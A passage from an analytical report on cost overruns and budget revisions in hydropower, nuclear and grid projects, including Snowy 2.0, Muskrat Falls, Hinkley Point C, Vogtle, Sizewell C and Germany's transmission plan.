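In nominal terms, the A$22.2 billion target is 264% above the budget at the final investment decision and about 1,000% above Turnbull's figure. The dams Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied had a mean cost overrun of 96% in real terms.

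The 10% rise in capacity, to 2,200 MW, does not explain the cost increase, because the equipment could already produce that much and the contractors only had to drop a contractual cap, at no cost. The estimates exclude the transmission lines that will connect the plant to the grid. In 2023 and again in 2026, Snowy Hydro blamed a design that was immature at the final investment decision. That explanation is partly an admission that the A$6.1 billion budget was flawed, since estimators can allow for a design they know is unfinished.

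### What Snowy Hydro knew before each announcement

In February 2022, the main contractor, a joint venture called Future Generation, considered itself well over budget and asked for extra payments. By November, Snowy Hydro had recorded 47 open claims and four notices of further claims, relating to A$2.35 billion and 664 extra days. That month, Snowy Hydro told a Senate committee that the approved budget was A$5.9 billion.

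Until 11 May 2023, Snowy Hydro's reports to the government departments overseeing it assessed the Snowy 2.0 hydropower project as on track for cost and schedule. The company later told the Australian National Audit Office that this reflected the "formal governance position", because nobody had approved a new baseline or drawn on the contingency. The assessment was accurate in that sense, but it did not indicate the likely cost. The departments did have some warning, since a May 2022 update mentioned a possible review of cost and schedule.

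Ministers announced the A$12 billion figure in the *Snowy Hydro Corporate Plan update*, a release from the energy department (DCCEEW), and said there that the previous government had not made serious problems public. The contractor did ask for money before the government changed in May 2022, but Snowy Hydro continued to report the project as on track for about a year after the change.

The A$12 billion budget depended on a large improvement in performance. The consultancy McKinsey advised Snowy Hydro that the project could finish for A$10.5–12 billion if work reached an "aspirational level" within 18 months. It thought productivity could rise by 50% across all work fronts. If the existing dysfunction continued, McKinsey expected a "cost to complete" of A$13–14 billion and full power only in July 2032. In the first scenario, "cost to complete" meant money still to be spent. If it meant the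 same in the second, the total would have been about A$17–18 billion.

Snowy Hydro therefore adopted the top of the range for the good scenario. This would be a cautious budget if the improvement were nearly certain, but the contractor's own estimate of the remaining cost was 22% above Snowy Hydro's. Snowy Hydro had not calculated the budget's contingency from probabilities, saying it did not know how likely the risks were. The board asked managers to consider getting a probabilistic estimate. Without one, nobody could say whether A$12 billion had an 80% chance of being enough (P80), a 50% chance (P50) or a much lower one.

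By March 2025, Snowy Hydro internally rated the risk of exceeding the budget as "almost certain". It publicly announced a cost review that October in *Cost Reassessment Underway for On-Schedule Snowy 2.0* (2025), blaming low productivity, a fourth tunnel boring machine and more expensive supplies. The title's claim that the project was on schedule was doubtful. Two weeks earlier, the contractor had forecast full operation in May 2029, five months late, and Snowy Hydro formally objected to that forecast on the day it published the statement. Snowy Hydro's own risk-adjusted forecast in July had been September 2029, close to the date it now gives.

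An earlier audit did not identify the problem. In 2022 the Australian National Audit Office found the governance of the project's early stages effective, but it had examined whether Snowy Hydro had suitable management arrangements, and a company can have these and still have a budget that is far too low. Auditors also depend on written records. Snowy Hydro held about 61 meetings to negotiate the 2023 contract without formal agendas or minutes, and its board minutes do not record the "key factors" behind managers' recommendation to approve the new terms.

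### Who pays for the overrun

The original contract seemed to protect taxpayers because it had a fixed price of A$5.11 billion, more than 85% of the approved cost, and the contractor bore most of the risk of extra cost and delay. As late as July 2023, Snowy Hydro's managers described it to the board as highly favourable.

The contract was favourable only while the contractors could absorb the losses. Clough, which held 35% of the joint venture, went into administration in December 2022. Voith, which supplies the generating equipment, said it would abandon the project if its losses continued. Advisers estimated in August 2022 that putting the work out to tender again would take 25 to 34 months and cost 35% to 46% of the original contract value. Snowy Hydro could have kept to the contract and fought the claims. Its staff thought it was well placed to defend against them, but managers expected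 long legal disputes and further delay.

Snowy Hydro chose a new contract that reimburses the contractor's costs and sets a target cost. The contractor keeps part of any saving below the target and loses some of its reimbursement and fee if costs exceed it. This loss is capped, and Snowy Hydro pays all further costs once the cap is reached. Snowy Hydro also paid to settle the contractor's old claims, which it thought would probably be worth about A$1.03 billion if pursued to the end.

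Under the new terms, for example, Snowy Hydro reimburses whatever pay the contractor's side negotiates with its workers, so the contractor has little financial reason to resist a large rise. Snowy Hydro hired an adviser to check that the 2025 pay deal, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, was reasonable. The adviser said it was but supplied no analysis.

The Australian National Audit Office concluded that the Australian government now bears most of the cost risk and that Snowy Hydro lacked the information to manage that risk. The project had no agreed baseline schedule, and consultants who reviewed 26 items in the contractor's cost forecast accepted only two without reservation. The contractor could not produce a record of approval for 385 of its 467 subcontracts above A$200,000.

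Snowy Hydro's chief executive, Dennis Barnes, argues that the new contract prevented an even larger increase, EconoTimes reports, and the joint venture calls the fixed-price contract unworkable. They may be right that the old contract would have collapsed, but that is a poor defence of the new terms, since the auditors found that the incentive payments were not working as intended. A fixed price protects a budget only to the extent that the contractor can bear a loss.

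### Muskrat Falls

The Canadian inquiry could examine people's intentions more closely because its judge, Richard LeBlanc, heard months of testimony. In December 2012, the province of Newfoundland and Labrador approved Muskrat Falls, an 824 MW power station in Labrador with a transmission link of about 1,100 km to the island of Newfoundland. Nalcor Energy, a company owned by the province, estimated the construction cost at C$6.2 billion, or C$7.4 billion with financing. By 2023, when the link was finally ready for service, the total with financing had reached about C$13.5 billion, 82% above the estimate.

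Nalcor's estimate included a P50 contingency for ordinary uncertainty in quantities, prices and productivity. It excluded an exposure of about C$500 million that Nalcor's consultant had calculated for "strategic" risks, such as competition for skilled workers. Nalcor's managers argued that the province, as owner, would cover these risks by contributing more equity. Keeping a reserve outside the project budget can be sensible, because project teams tend to spend whatever they hold, but the owner has to know that it is holding the reserve. LeBlanc found that Nalcor had not told the government about the C$500 million. The planned schedule also had less than a 3% chance of success, according to the risk analysis.

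Nalcor again failed to disclose its internal forecast in 2013, before the province completed the financing. The forecast had reached about C$7.0 billion, but Nalcor gave the government a figure of C$6.5 billion. LeBlanc concluded in 2020 that Nalcor executives had concealed information that would have weakened the case for the project. He also blamed the government, which had made up its mind to build the project and did too little to check what Nalcor told it.

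This is much stronger evidence of strategic misrepresentation than a large overrun alone could be, but concealment explains only part of the error. By 2017 the forecast construction cost had risen by C$3.9 billion to C$10.1 billion. If Nalcor had included the whole C$500 million allowance, it would have covered about an eighth of that increase. The consultant's risk analysis was far too optimistic, so an honest budget based on it would still have been much too low.

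### A hydropower project that stayed close to budget

Ontario Power Generation approved its Lower Mattagami project at C$2.6 billion in 2010 and finished it in early 2015, close to budget and several months ahead of schedule. The project added about 440 MW at four existing sites on a river in northern Ontario. Three stations each got one more generating unit, and a new station replaced the old one at the fourth site.

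The builders of Lower Mattagami already had dams, reservoirs and decades of operating records, and they did similar work at three of the sites. Snowy 2.0 also had existing reservoirs but still went over budget. It probably mattered more that Lower Mattagami needed no long tunnels through poorly known rock. Muskrat Falls was a new dam with a very long transmission link, built by a company with little experience of projects that size. One successful project is not enough to show which of these differences mattered most.

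Lower Mattagami's performance against its budget also depends on which estimate is used for comparison. Ontario's Auditor General later reported that the project's estimated cost had risen by about C$1 billion before approval.

### Sunk cost and the decision to finish Snowy 2.0

Money that an owner has already spent and cannot recover is a sunk cost. It is the same whether the owner finishes the project or stops, so it should not affect the choice. What matters is the cost to complete, meaning the money still to be spent. Finishing is worthwhile if:

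Future benefits > cost to complete − cost of stopping

All three are present values, with the benefits net of future running costs. The cost of stopping includes paying off contractors and making the site safe, minus the proceeds from anything the owner can sell. This cost counts in favour of finishing, because finishing avoids it.

Snowy Hydro uses "cost to complete" differently, to mean the total cost, including past spending. The Queenslander's *Snowy 2.0 exit cost unknown despite price blowout* (2026) reports that Barnes told senators the company had already invested "just under $12 billion". Snowy Hydro's A$22.2 billion target includes that money, so the remaining cost is about A$10 billion, or A$13 billion in the worse scenario.

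In mid-2023 the remaining cost was estimated at A$7.7 billion. Snowy Hydro has since spent almost exactly that amount and now needs more than that to finish. In this way, a project can pass the test at every decision even if nobody would have approved it at its full cost.

Progress figures can also mislead. In March 2026, Snowy Hydro said the project was 73% complete, but it had spent A$11.1 billion, only half of the new target. Going from 40% to 73% cost about A$0.2 billion per percentage point. At that rate, the final 27 points would cost less than A$6 billion, but the target leaves about A$11 billion for them. Either the remaining work costs much more per percentage point, or the 73% figure overstates the progress so far.

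There is a serious case for finishing the project. Xinhua's *Australia's largest renewable energy project to face 12-fold increase in cost* (2026) reports that the climate and energy minister, Chris Bowen, and the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, call completion the responsible course. The plant could run at full power for about 160 hours, enough to help the grid through a long spell of little wind and sun. *White elephant?* (Blakers, Armstrong-Thawley and Weber, 2025) argues that the plant will last 150 years and work with batteries to displace gas. However, the 150 years apply only to the concrete structures; the motors and generators have a design life of 50 years. Distant benefits also add little to present value. At a 5% discount rate, a dollar of benefit in 100 years is worth less than one cent today.

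Barnes also told senators that replacing Snowy 2.0 with batteries would cost A$80 billion. That figure is for 42,000 MW of eight-hour batteries, which would store almost as much energy as Snowy 2.0 but deliver 19 times as much power. At the same unit price, batteries that matched only Snowy 2.0's power for eight hours would cost about A$4 billion. A fair figure lies somewhere between the two, depending on how often the grid will need more than eight hours of storage and what else could meet that need, including gas plants that run rarely.

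The former energy executive Woodley (2026), however, argues in *Snowy 2.0* that stopping the project may still be the least bad choice, and asks for a proper cost-benefit analysis. He and the energy economist Bruce Mountain had earlier put the full cost at A$42 billion, according to MacroBusiness' *Snowy Hydro 2.0 is a failure in every conceivable way* (2026), although the parts listed there (A$20 billion for construction, A$12 billion for transmission and A$8 billion for interest) add up to A$40 billion. The full cost is useful for judging the original decision, but the decision to stop should depend only on the costs that stopping would avoid. Those exclude interest on money already borrowed and any power line that the grid needs anyway.

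In DCCEEW's *Interview with Kim Landers, ABC AM*, Bowen defended the A$12 billion budget by saying that the project still had a net value of A$3 billion and was 40% built, so cancelling it would waste money. The net value at least partly reflects future costs and benefits. Citing the 40% already built is a sunk-cost argument unless the point is that less remains to be spent, and the remaining cost has since grown. Another A$10 billion, spent mostly in the late 2020s, would be worth about A$5 billion in 2018 terms at a 7% discount rate. That would eliminate the A$3 billion net value unless expected benefits have risen. Even then, finishing could be right, because the project's net value counts money already spent.

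Neither side has published an analysis comparing the costs and benefits of finishing the project with those of stopping it. Snowy Hydro has never modelled the cost of terminating the project, and Hannam (2026), in *Snowy puts its hands out for government money*, notes that it gave no net present value with the new target, although it had done so in earlier resets. The consultancy GHD estimated that the project would save electricity customers about A$7 billion in present value, which is less than the remaining cost, but customer savings are not the same as total benefits and GHD did not do a cost-benefit analysis. Finishing may well be the better choice, particularly if stopping would cost several billion dollars. But the government is preparing to commit at least another A$10 billion without having shown that finishing is better, so Woodley's request for an analysis is reasonable even if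 his preferred answer is wrong.

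## What case records and cost breakdowns show about nuclear plants

Snowy Hydro approved its budget before it had a mature design, and the owners of several recent reactors did the same. Published figures are detailed enough to follow the estimates for three nuclear projects from approval to the present. The French state-owned utility EDF is building Hinkley Point C in south-west England and has built Flamanville 3 in Normandy, both of which use the EPR, or European pressurised water reactor. Vogtle 3 and 4 in the US state of Georgia use the AP1000, designed by the American company Westinghouse.

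### Three estimate histories

The Hinkley figures below come from *Sizewell C* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog; two World Nuclear News articles, *EDF revises Hinkley Point C schedule and costs* and *EDF announces Hinkley Point C delay and rise in project cost*; and EDF's *Half-year financial report* (2026). The €13.2 billion figure for Flamanville also comes from the National Audit Office. The other Flamanville figures come from press reports that two campaign groups republished, Together Against Sizewell C as *EPR reactor a monumental fiasco* (2020) and Salisbury CND as *France, new reactor Flamanville* (2025). The Vogtle totals come from the Associated Press.

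| Plant | Date | Estimate | Prices | Interest | Start of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinkley Point C (two reactors) | 2016, final investment decision | £17.9 billion | 2015 | Excluded | End of 2025 |
| | January 2021 | £22–23 billion | 2015 | Excluded | June 2026 |
| | May 2022 | £25–26 billion | 2015 | Excluded | June 2027 |
| | January 2024 | £31–34 billion | 2015 | Excluded | 2030 or later |
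| | July 2026 | About £35 billion | 2015 | Excluded | 2030 |
| Flamanville 3 (one reactor) | 2006 | €3.3 billion | Mid-2000s | Excluded | 2012 |
| | October 2019 | €12.4 billion | 2015 | Excluded | 2023 |
| | May 2026 | €13.2 billion | 2015 | Excluded | 2026 |
| | January 2025, state auditors | €23.7 billion | 2023 | Included | – |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 (two reactors) | 2009 | About $14 billion | Nominal | Included | 2016 and 2017 |
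| | 2024 | About $35 billion | Nominal | Included | 2023 and 2024 |

Every estimate for Hinkley is in 2015 prices, so general inflation explains none of the increase. The latest estimate is 96% above the budget at the final investment decision. Digital Look's *EDF reports lower earnings after fresh Hinkley Point impairment*, citing the Financial Times, converts that estimate from £35 billion to almost £49 billion in today's money. Comparing £49 billion with the original £18 billion would overstate the overrun, at about 170%, because the original budget would also be higher in today's money, at roughly £25 billion.

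EDF's forecasts during construction were unreliable too. In January 2021, two years after building began, it expected to finish 23% to 28% over budget, less than a third of the overrun it now expects.

EDF's *2025 Management Report* (2026) says that another year's delay would add £1 billion to the plant's cost, which looks low. Since 2016, the first reactor's start date has slipped by about four and a half years and the estimate has risen by £17 billion, or nearly £4 billion per year of delay. Much of that increase paid for extra work rather than the delay itself, but projects that slip tend to need extra work too. The £1 billion also excludes the cost of capital. If EDF and its partner have £30 billion tied up in the plant and could earn 5% a year on it elsewhere, a year's delay costs them another £1.5 billion.

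More delay is quite possible at Hinkley, where the main task is now installing pipes, cables and machinery. EDF's *2026 Half-year results* (2026) reports that this work is behind schedule and that workers, who doubled their pace in late 2025 and again in early 2026, now have to double it once more. In Policy Brief's *Abandon Hinkley Point C, Sizewell C and Wylfa* (2026), the energy policy researcher Stephen Thomas, a critic of the project, expects completion no earlier than 2032.

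British electricity customers do not pay for Hinkley's overrun, because the government guaranteed a fixed real price for the plant's electricity rather than a return on its cost. EDF has written off £10.3 billion of its investment because of higher costs and delays, according to the National Audit Office. Its Chinese partner, CGN, stopped contributing after paying what it had originally promised. Hinkley's fixed price has held, unlike Snowy 2.0's, largely because EDF has been able to absorb the loss. The French state owns EDF, so French taxpayers now bear the risk.

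### What Flamanville 3 and Vogtle cost

EDF declared Flamanville 3 commissioned in April 2026, 14 years after the planned date. It then moved €15.8 billion in its accounts from assets under construction to assets in operation, including €3.5 billion of interest. That leaves €12.3 billion for construction, not adjusted for inflation. The figure excludes €475 million for work connected with the first full inspection and a replacement reactor vessel head, as well as the part of the weld repair costs that EDF charged directly to its profits.

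In 2020 the French state auditors, the Cour des comptes, added €6.7 billion that EDF had not counted, most of it interest, to EDF's €12.4 billion, for a total of €19.1 billion. Most of the difference between that total and their 2025 figure of €23.7 billion comes from moving from 2015 to 2023 prices.

The National Audit Office calculates an overrun of 300% to 310% for Flamanville. It labels both the original €3.3 billion estimate and the latest €13.2 billion estimate as 2015 prices, although EDF published the first figure in 2006. French consumer prices rose by about 13% between 2006 and 2015. If nobody adjusted the original estimate for inflation, it should be about €3.7 billion in 2015 prices, and the real overrun should be about 250%.

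Filings by Georgia Power, the largest owner of Vogtle, show the approved and actual costs of its 45.7% share without interest. State regulators approved about $4.4 billion in 2009, and the company spent about $10.7 billion, an overrun of roughly 143% in nominal terms. If Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company, had not paid to settle its guarantee of the construction contract, Georgia Power would have spent about $1.7 billion more, and the overrun would have been about 180%.

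Westinghouse accepted a largely fixed price for Vogtle and went bankrupt in 2017, four years after workers poured the first reactor concrete. Vogtle's owners then took over the project and the risk of further overruns. The same year, the owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned two unfinished reactors of the same design after spending about $9 billion. The American record is therefore worse than Vogtle's overrun alone suggests.

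### Starting construction before the design is complete

When EDF approved Hinkley in 2016, engineers had finished the outline design but only about 10% of the detailed design, according to the National Audit Office. The detailed design shows where each reinforcing bar, pipe support and cable tray goes. The designs for Flamanville and Olkiluoto 3 were similarly incomplete when their owners committed the money. Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish EPR, cost about four times its original estimate.

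Missing drawings raise costs. If a drawing arrives late, a crew may wait on full pay or move to less urgent work and come back later. If the crew builds from a provisional drawing and the design then changes, it may have to break out concrete or cut welds and redo the work. In a nuclear plant, the builder also has to repeat inspections and update the safety paperwork. Meanwhile, the owner keeps paying for cranes, offices, security and supervisors, plus interest on everything spent so far.

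Suppose an owner has borrowed and spent £10 billion at 6% interest, and running the site costs £500 million a year. If one late drawing delays the whole project by six months, the owner pays £300 million in interest and £250 million in site costs, even if no one has to redo any work. A late drawing for a task with several months to spare might cost almost nothing, so the number of late drawings is a poor guide to the extra cost.

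The first small modular reactor in a G7 country appears to have the same problem. Small modular reactors are meant to be cheap because manufacturers can make many identical parts in factories. Ontario Power Generation, which finished the Lower Mattagami hydropower project close to budget, is building four 300 MW BWRX-300 units at Darlington, near Toronto. In May 2025 the province approved a budget of C$20.9 billion for all four, including C$7.7 billion for the first unit and the systems all four will share.

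In November 2026 Ontario Power Generation announced that its first small modular reactor would cost more than C$7.7 billion and miss its target date of October 2030. The company blamed unfinished engineering by GE Vernova Hitachi, the reactor's designer, according to World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026). A spokesperson for GE Vernova Hitachi accepted that design maturity mattered, but also pointed to procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risks. Ontario Power Generation has not given a new total and expects to finish most of its reassessment by mid-2027. It had approved a definite budget and completion date before its supplier finished the design.

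These cases don't prove that immature design was the main cause. All the projects also involved new suppliers or a workforce that had not built a reactor for years, either of which can cause delay. The Cour des comptes' *La filière EPR* (2025) cites the court's 2020 audit of Flamanville, which criticised EDF's project monitoring and the government's slowness to recognise that the industry had lost technical skills. A finished design would not have made up for missing skills such as welding to nuclear standards.

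The cost engineers' guidelines for nuclear plants also make Hinkley's 96% overrun less surprising. They allow for costs 40% to 100% above a Class 4 estimate, which is made when the project definition is 1% to 15% complete. The comparison is rough because project definition and detailed design are different measures. But if Hinkley's estimate was in or near that class, EDF needed to budget far more contingency or wait until the project was better defined.

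### Where the extra money went

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) tried to identify what had made American nuclear plants more expensive. For 1976 to 1987, they used a federal database that divided the cost of a standard plant into about 60 categories, such as the turbine, the reactor building and site supervision. They compared each category's cost across years to calculate how much it had contributed to the total increase.

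Roughly 70% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, planning and temporary site facilities, which do not belong to any one part of the plant. The reactor and other standard equipment contributed much less. The study also found that later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first, the opposite of what manufacturers usually expect.

The researchers then examined the containment building, the thick steel and concrete structure around the reactor, over a longer period. They separated the amount of material, its price, wages, and the rate at which workers put the material in place. The labour part of the calculation is:

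Labour cost = (quantity of material / quantity installed per hour) × hourly wage

The cost of a nuclear plant's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and stricter safety rules explained only part of the rise. Labour productivity at recent plants was as much as 13 times lower than the industry had expected. If workers install half as much per hour as estimated, the labour cost doubles even if the design, the wage and the price of concrete stay the same.

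This makes cheaper reactor equipment look like a weak remedy, because a budget depends more on how many hours people spend on the site. However, the cost headings show where the money went but not why. A new regulation, bad management or late drawings can all increase a supervisor's hours, and all three would appear under the same heading. The early data also describe a representative plant rather than individual projects, and they end in 1987. The study could not trace Vogtle's overrun in the same detail.

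### Different trends in different countries

Nuclear construction costs have risen in some countries and fallen in others. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs per kilowatt rose steeply from the late 1960s. French costs rose more slowly, Japanese costs were roughly level after 1980, and South Korean costs fell by about half between the country's first reactors and those begun in the 2000s. South Korea imported its early reactors from several foreign suppliers, then built a series of similar ones under a single state-owned utility.

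Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the comparison used overnight costs, which exclude interest and so leave out much of the cost of delay. They also objected that the South Korean figures came from the utility and had not been independently audited. Both criticisms are fair. Including interest would probably widen the gap with the United States, because South Korea built faster, but the unaudited figures could all be too low. South Korean prosecutors also found in 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from inadequate checks.

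Estimates of how much French reactor costs rose depend heavily on the data used. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, inferred costs from EDF's yearly investment totals and concluded that the cost per kilowatt had more than tripled over the programme. In 2012 the Cour des comptes published costs for individual plants, which showed a much smaller rise. Still, reactors did not get cheaper as France built 58 of them, even though the programme had one owner and a few standard designs.

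Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) offer a partial explanation in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*. In French and American data, costs fell when the same firm built the same design again. Experience with reactors in general did not lower costs, and new designs tended to raise them. France moved to larger and more complex models several times, and American utilities hired many firms to build plants that were rarely identical.

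Chinese costs are the hardest to check. Shangwei Liu and colleagues found in *Nature* in 2025 that Chinese costs fell by about half in the 2000s and then stayed level. The National Audit Office lists the cost of China's two EPRs, at Taishan, as unavailable, but the Cour des comptes puts their overrun at 60%. Both auditors say the reactors were five years late. If the 60% figure is right, the EPR went over budget even in a country with an active nuclear industry, but by much less than in Europe, so both the new design and the country where it was built seem to have affected the overruns.

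Construction times are better documented than costs, and the recent Western projects look unusually slow. Of the reactors that started supplying electricity between 1951 and 2020, 84% took less than nine years to build, and about two-thirds of those begun since 2000 are in China and Russia. Developers abandoned about 90 other reactors after construction had begun, many of them in the United States. Neither a short construction time nor a falling cost per kilowatt proves that a budget was accurate. Oxford Global Projects found smaller overruns in Japan, possibly because costs there were stable, though not low, and an estimator can predict a stable cost from the previous plant.

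### Whether later reactors cost less

Companies building reactors say that the first one in a country bears the cost of lessons they can use on later ones. For example, manufacturers of the turbine-hall equipment for Hinkley's first unit had to stop for inspection at about 35,000 points, and EDF's chief executive, Bernard Fontana, told investors that this would fall to 1,000 for Sizewell C, a planned copy of Hinkley on England's east coast. Framatome, which makes the reactors, expects a much smaller reduction, apparently about a third, for EDF's next French design. Fewer stops should save time and money, but nobody has published the saving in pounds.

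Vogtle is a useful test of whether lessons from one reactor reduce the cost of the next, because its second reactor followed the first by about nine months. Officials at the U.S. Department of Energy have said that Unit 4 cost about 20% less than Unit 3. That figure depends on how the owners divided shared costs, and crews moved directly from one unit to the other, an advantage that a plant elsewhere would not have. Unit 4 still went well over budget. If the original budget was split equally and the two units together overran by 143%, a 20% difference implies overruns of about 170% for Unit 3 and 116% for Unit 4.

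The Darlington budget already includes a saving on later units. Excluding about C$1.6 billion for shared systems, it includes C$6.1 billion for the first unit and an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, or 28% less. If the first unit costs more than budgeted, the later units could cost 28% less than the first and still exceed their budgets.

France plans six reactors of a simplified design, the EPR2. EDF first estimated their cost at €51.7 billion, then raised the estimate to €67.4 billion in 2023 and €72.8 billion in December 2025, all in 2020 prices. World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (2026) reports that the Cour des comptes now puts the cost at €84 billion in 2025 values, so most or all of the difference from €72.8 billion is inflation. In real terms, the estimate has grown by 41% before the final investment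 decision, which EDF expects by the end of 2026.

The six EPR2s would cost about €12 billion each, compared with nearly €14 billion for Flamanville 3 in the same prices. That is a modest saving for a series of six, given how badly Flamanville went, and may mean that EDF's estimates have become more realistic. In its 2025 report, the Cour des comptes advised waiting to commit until the financing was secure and the detailed design had reached its planned stage.

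Sizewell C offers the strongest case that a repeat plant can cost less. About 85% of its above-ground design copies Hinkley, and when the British government approved it in July 2025, Hinkley's engineers had finished more than 99% of the detailed design for civil works and 85% for mechanical work. Approval came at least 28 months later than planned, and the National Audit Office thinks the project used that time to improve its estimates. The government set two cost thresholds for sharing risk between investors and consumers, and the company building the plant works to a lower baseline.

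| Sizewell C estimate | 2024–25 prices | 2015 prices | Against Hinkley's latest £35 billion | Against Hinkley's original £17.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company baseline | £38.2 billion | £27.2 billion | −22% | +52% |
| Lower threshold, about P50 | £40.5 billion | £28.7 billion | −18% | +60% |
| Higher threshold, about P90 | £47.7 billion | £33.8 billion | −3% | +89% |

*Sizewell C the Unanswered Questions* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Sizewell C, objects that the advertised saving of about 20% is measured against Hinkley's current cost, which is much higher than its original budget. This is true, but the current cost is the right comparison for judging whether building the same design again saves money. The original budget is relevant to a different claim, that a mature EPR can be built for what EDF once promised, and Sizewell's own estimates contradict that claim. Sizewell's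 baseline estimate also excludes some costs, mainly a £1.6 billion payment to Hinkley for its designs and experience, so the lower threshold is a better central estimate.

The difference between the two thresholds matters more. The P90 figure is only 18% above the P50 figure. For a nuclear project with 30% to 75% of its definition complete, the cost engineers' guidelines put the equivalent gap at 10% to 40%, so 18% is reasonable if design maturity determines the risk. Past projects suggest a much wider gap. The median overrun for pressurised water reactors in Oxford Global Projects' data is 47%, which would raise the lower threshold to about £60 billion. Most of those reactors began with less complete designs, so £60 billion is probably too pessimistic for Sizewell, but £47.7 billion looks too low for a cost with only a 10% chance of being exceeded.

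By its own assessment, the company has high confidence or better in about 59% of its estimate, including money already spent and fixed-price contracts. If that part proves accurate, the other 41% would have to overrun by about 50% to reach the higher threshold, after allowing for the payment to Hinkley. The less certain part includes groundworks specific to the Sizewell site, which engineers cannot copy from Hinkley. It also includes installing mechanical and electrical equipment. Hinkley is behind schedule on that work, so Sizewell's engineers can learn little from it about finishing the installation.

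British consumers have more at stake at Sizewell than at Hinkley, because they share the construction risk and started paying through their bills in late 2025. The Public Accounts Committee concludes in *Sizewell C* (2026) that costs are "highly likely" to exceed the baseline. At the higher threshold, it calculates, consumers could pay £9.8 billion more during construction and £12 billion more over the plant's life, while private investors would put in only another £30 million. The committee wants the company to release the scenarios behind its thresholds, which would let outsiders check whether the P90 figure allows for overruns like those on earlier EPRs.

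A 2025 review found Sizewell on track against its 2024 estimate, but its groundworks will not be complete until about March 2029. Hinkley completed its groundworks in June 2019. In January 2021 EDF still expected Hinkley to cost no more than £23 billion, and at least £12 billion of its £17 billion increase came after that date.

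## How budgets for grids and offshore wind have been revised

In databases of completed projects, power lines and wind farms have stayed much closer to budget than reactors. Yet official cost totals for grids now under construction have risen by tens of billions of euros. The largest offshore wind farm in the United States is 19% above its approved budget, with three-quarters of its turbines still to be installed.

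The newer figures are changes in an estimate, because the final cost is not yet known. They are harder to interpret than an overrun on a single plant, because grid planners add and drop lines every few years. If a planner adds ten lines that together cost €10 billion, the total rises by €10 billion even if every earlier estimate was right. To judge the estimates, we have to compare the estimated cost of the same network at two dates.

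### Germany's grid plan

Four companies run Germany's high-voltage transmission grid and regularly publish a joint plan for expanding it. The network that the regulator confirmed after the 2023 plan had an estimated cost of €323 billion up to 2045. Their latest plan, *Netzentwicklungsplan Strom 2037/2045, Version 2025, 2. Entwurf* (2026), estimates that the same network would now cost about €440 billion, or 36% more. However, the companies no longer propose to build that network and now plan for three possible paths, from low electricity use (A) to high (C).

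| € billion, to 2045 | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 network at its original cost | 323 | 323 | 323 |
| Change from higher prices | +117 | +117 | +117 |
| Change from fewer lines and cheaper designs | −76 | −48 | −50 |
| 2026 plan | 364 | 392 | 390 |

Comparing only the first and last rows gives an increase of 13% to 21%, which leaves out most of the rise in prices.

General inflation explains only a small part of the €117 billion. German consumer prices rose by 4% to 5% between 2023 and 2025, and by about 11% between 2022 and 2025. The same network became 23% to 30% more expensive in real terms, depending on which year's prices the original estimate used. The operators blame rising prices and shortages in the markets they buy from.

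The reductions have several causes. The operators expect less electricity demand than they did in 2023, and they have cut four to seven of the 17 additional connections to offshore wind farms. They also need only two of the five additional long-distance direct-current lines they had planned, and have priced both as overhead lines. Since 2015, German law had given underground cables priority on such routes, largely because of local opposition to pylons. Underground cables usually cost several times as much per kilometre as overhead lines, so the switch to overhead lines lowers the total without reducing capacity.

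Higher running costs will offset part of the saving. With fewer lines, the operators will more often have to pay power plants on either side of a bottleneck to change their output. They judged this cheaper than building the lines, and they may well be right, but investment totals don't include these payments. Some of the omitted lines may also still be built, because the operators have moved several from 2037 to 2045 or kept them as options.

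The total is still provisional. In June 2026 the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), provisionally accepted 118 of the operators' 159 proposed measures. It plans to confirm the final list at the end of 2026, according to Doll's presentation *Netzentwicklungsplan Strom 2025-2037/2045* (2026). A bill in the Bundestag would add projects worth about €44.65 billion to the legal list of required lines. Many of these projects are already in the operators' plan, so adding this amount to the plan's total would count them twice.

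### Britain's accelerated scheme and Eastern Green Link 1

British totals have grown mainly because planners added new power lines. In 2022 the electricity system operator estimated that a network to connect offshore wind by 2030 would cost £54 billion, and in 2024 it proposed another £58 billion of work for the years after that. The combined £112 billion is about double the first figure, but the increase comes from the added work and isn't evidence that the first estimate was wrong.

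The energy regulator, Ofgem, created the Accelerated Strategic Transmission Investment scheme in December 2022 to get the most urgent lines built faster. Current± puts the cost of the scheme's 26 projects at about £20 billion. The first two to receive funding, both undersea cables, account for £5.45 billion, or 27% of that. This is only weak evidence that £20 billion is too low, because the two may be among the largest projects.

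One of the two, Eastern Green Link 1, will carry 2 GW between Scotland and north-east England by high-voltage direct current. The regulator, Ofgem, allowed its owners £2.0 billion in *Eastern Green Link 1* (2024). *Ofgem approves £2.5bn Eastern Green Link 1* (Morby, 2024), published the same week, gave a figure 25% higher because Ofgem works in 2018–19 prices. The figures for the longer Eastern Green Link 2 differ for the same reason. Ofgem (2024) proposed £3.45 billion, while SSEN Transmission's *Eastern Green Link 2 receives provisional regulatory approval* gives about £4.3 billion in nominal terms. Comparing these figures without adjusting for price year would wrongly suggest that both projects were about 25% over budget before construction had properly begun.

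Ofgem had little to check the owners' request against because contract prices had risen so much that it considered cost benchmarks based on historic data "mostly obsolete". It thought the owners could have done more to attract bidders, but accepted their £1.66 billion for direct construction in full because it judged that renegotiating would save little and the delay would cost consumers more. The only cut was £43 million for a programme office. Ofgem's approval therefore shows that £2.0 billion was the going rate in a market short of suppliers, but not that it was a good price.

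The allowance can also rise. The owners wanted a P80 budget, but Ofgem funded only P50. They can apply later for the difference, for the cost of contract clauses that tie suppliers' prices to copper, aluminium and oil, and for unforeseen events that cost more than £20 million each. If the allowance reaches £2.3 billion and the owners spend all of it, a researcher could report an overrun of 15% against the original allowance or zero against the final one.

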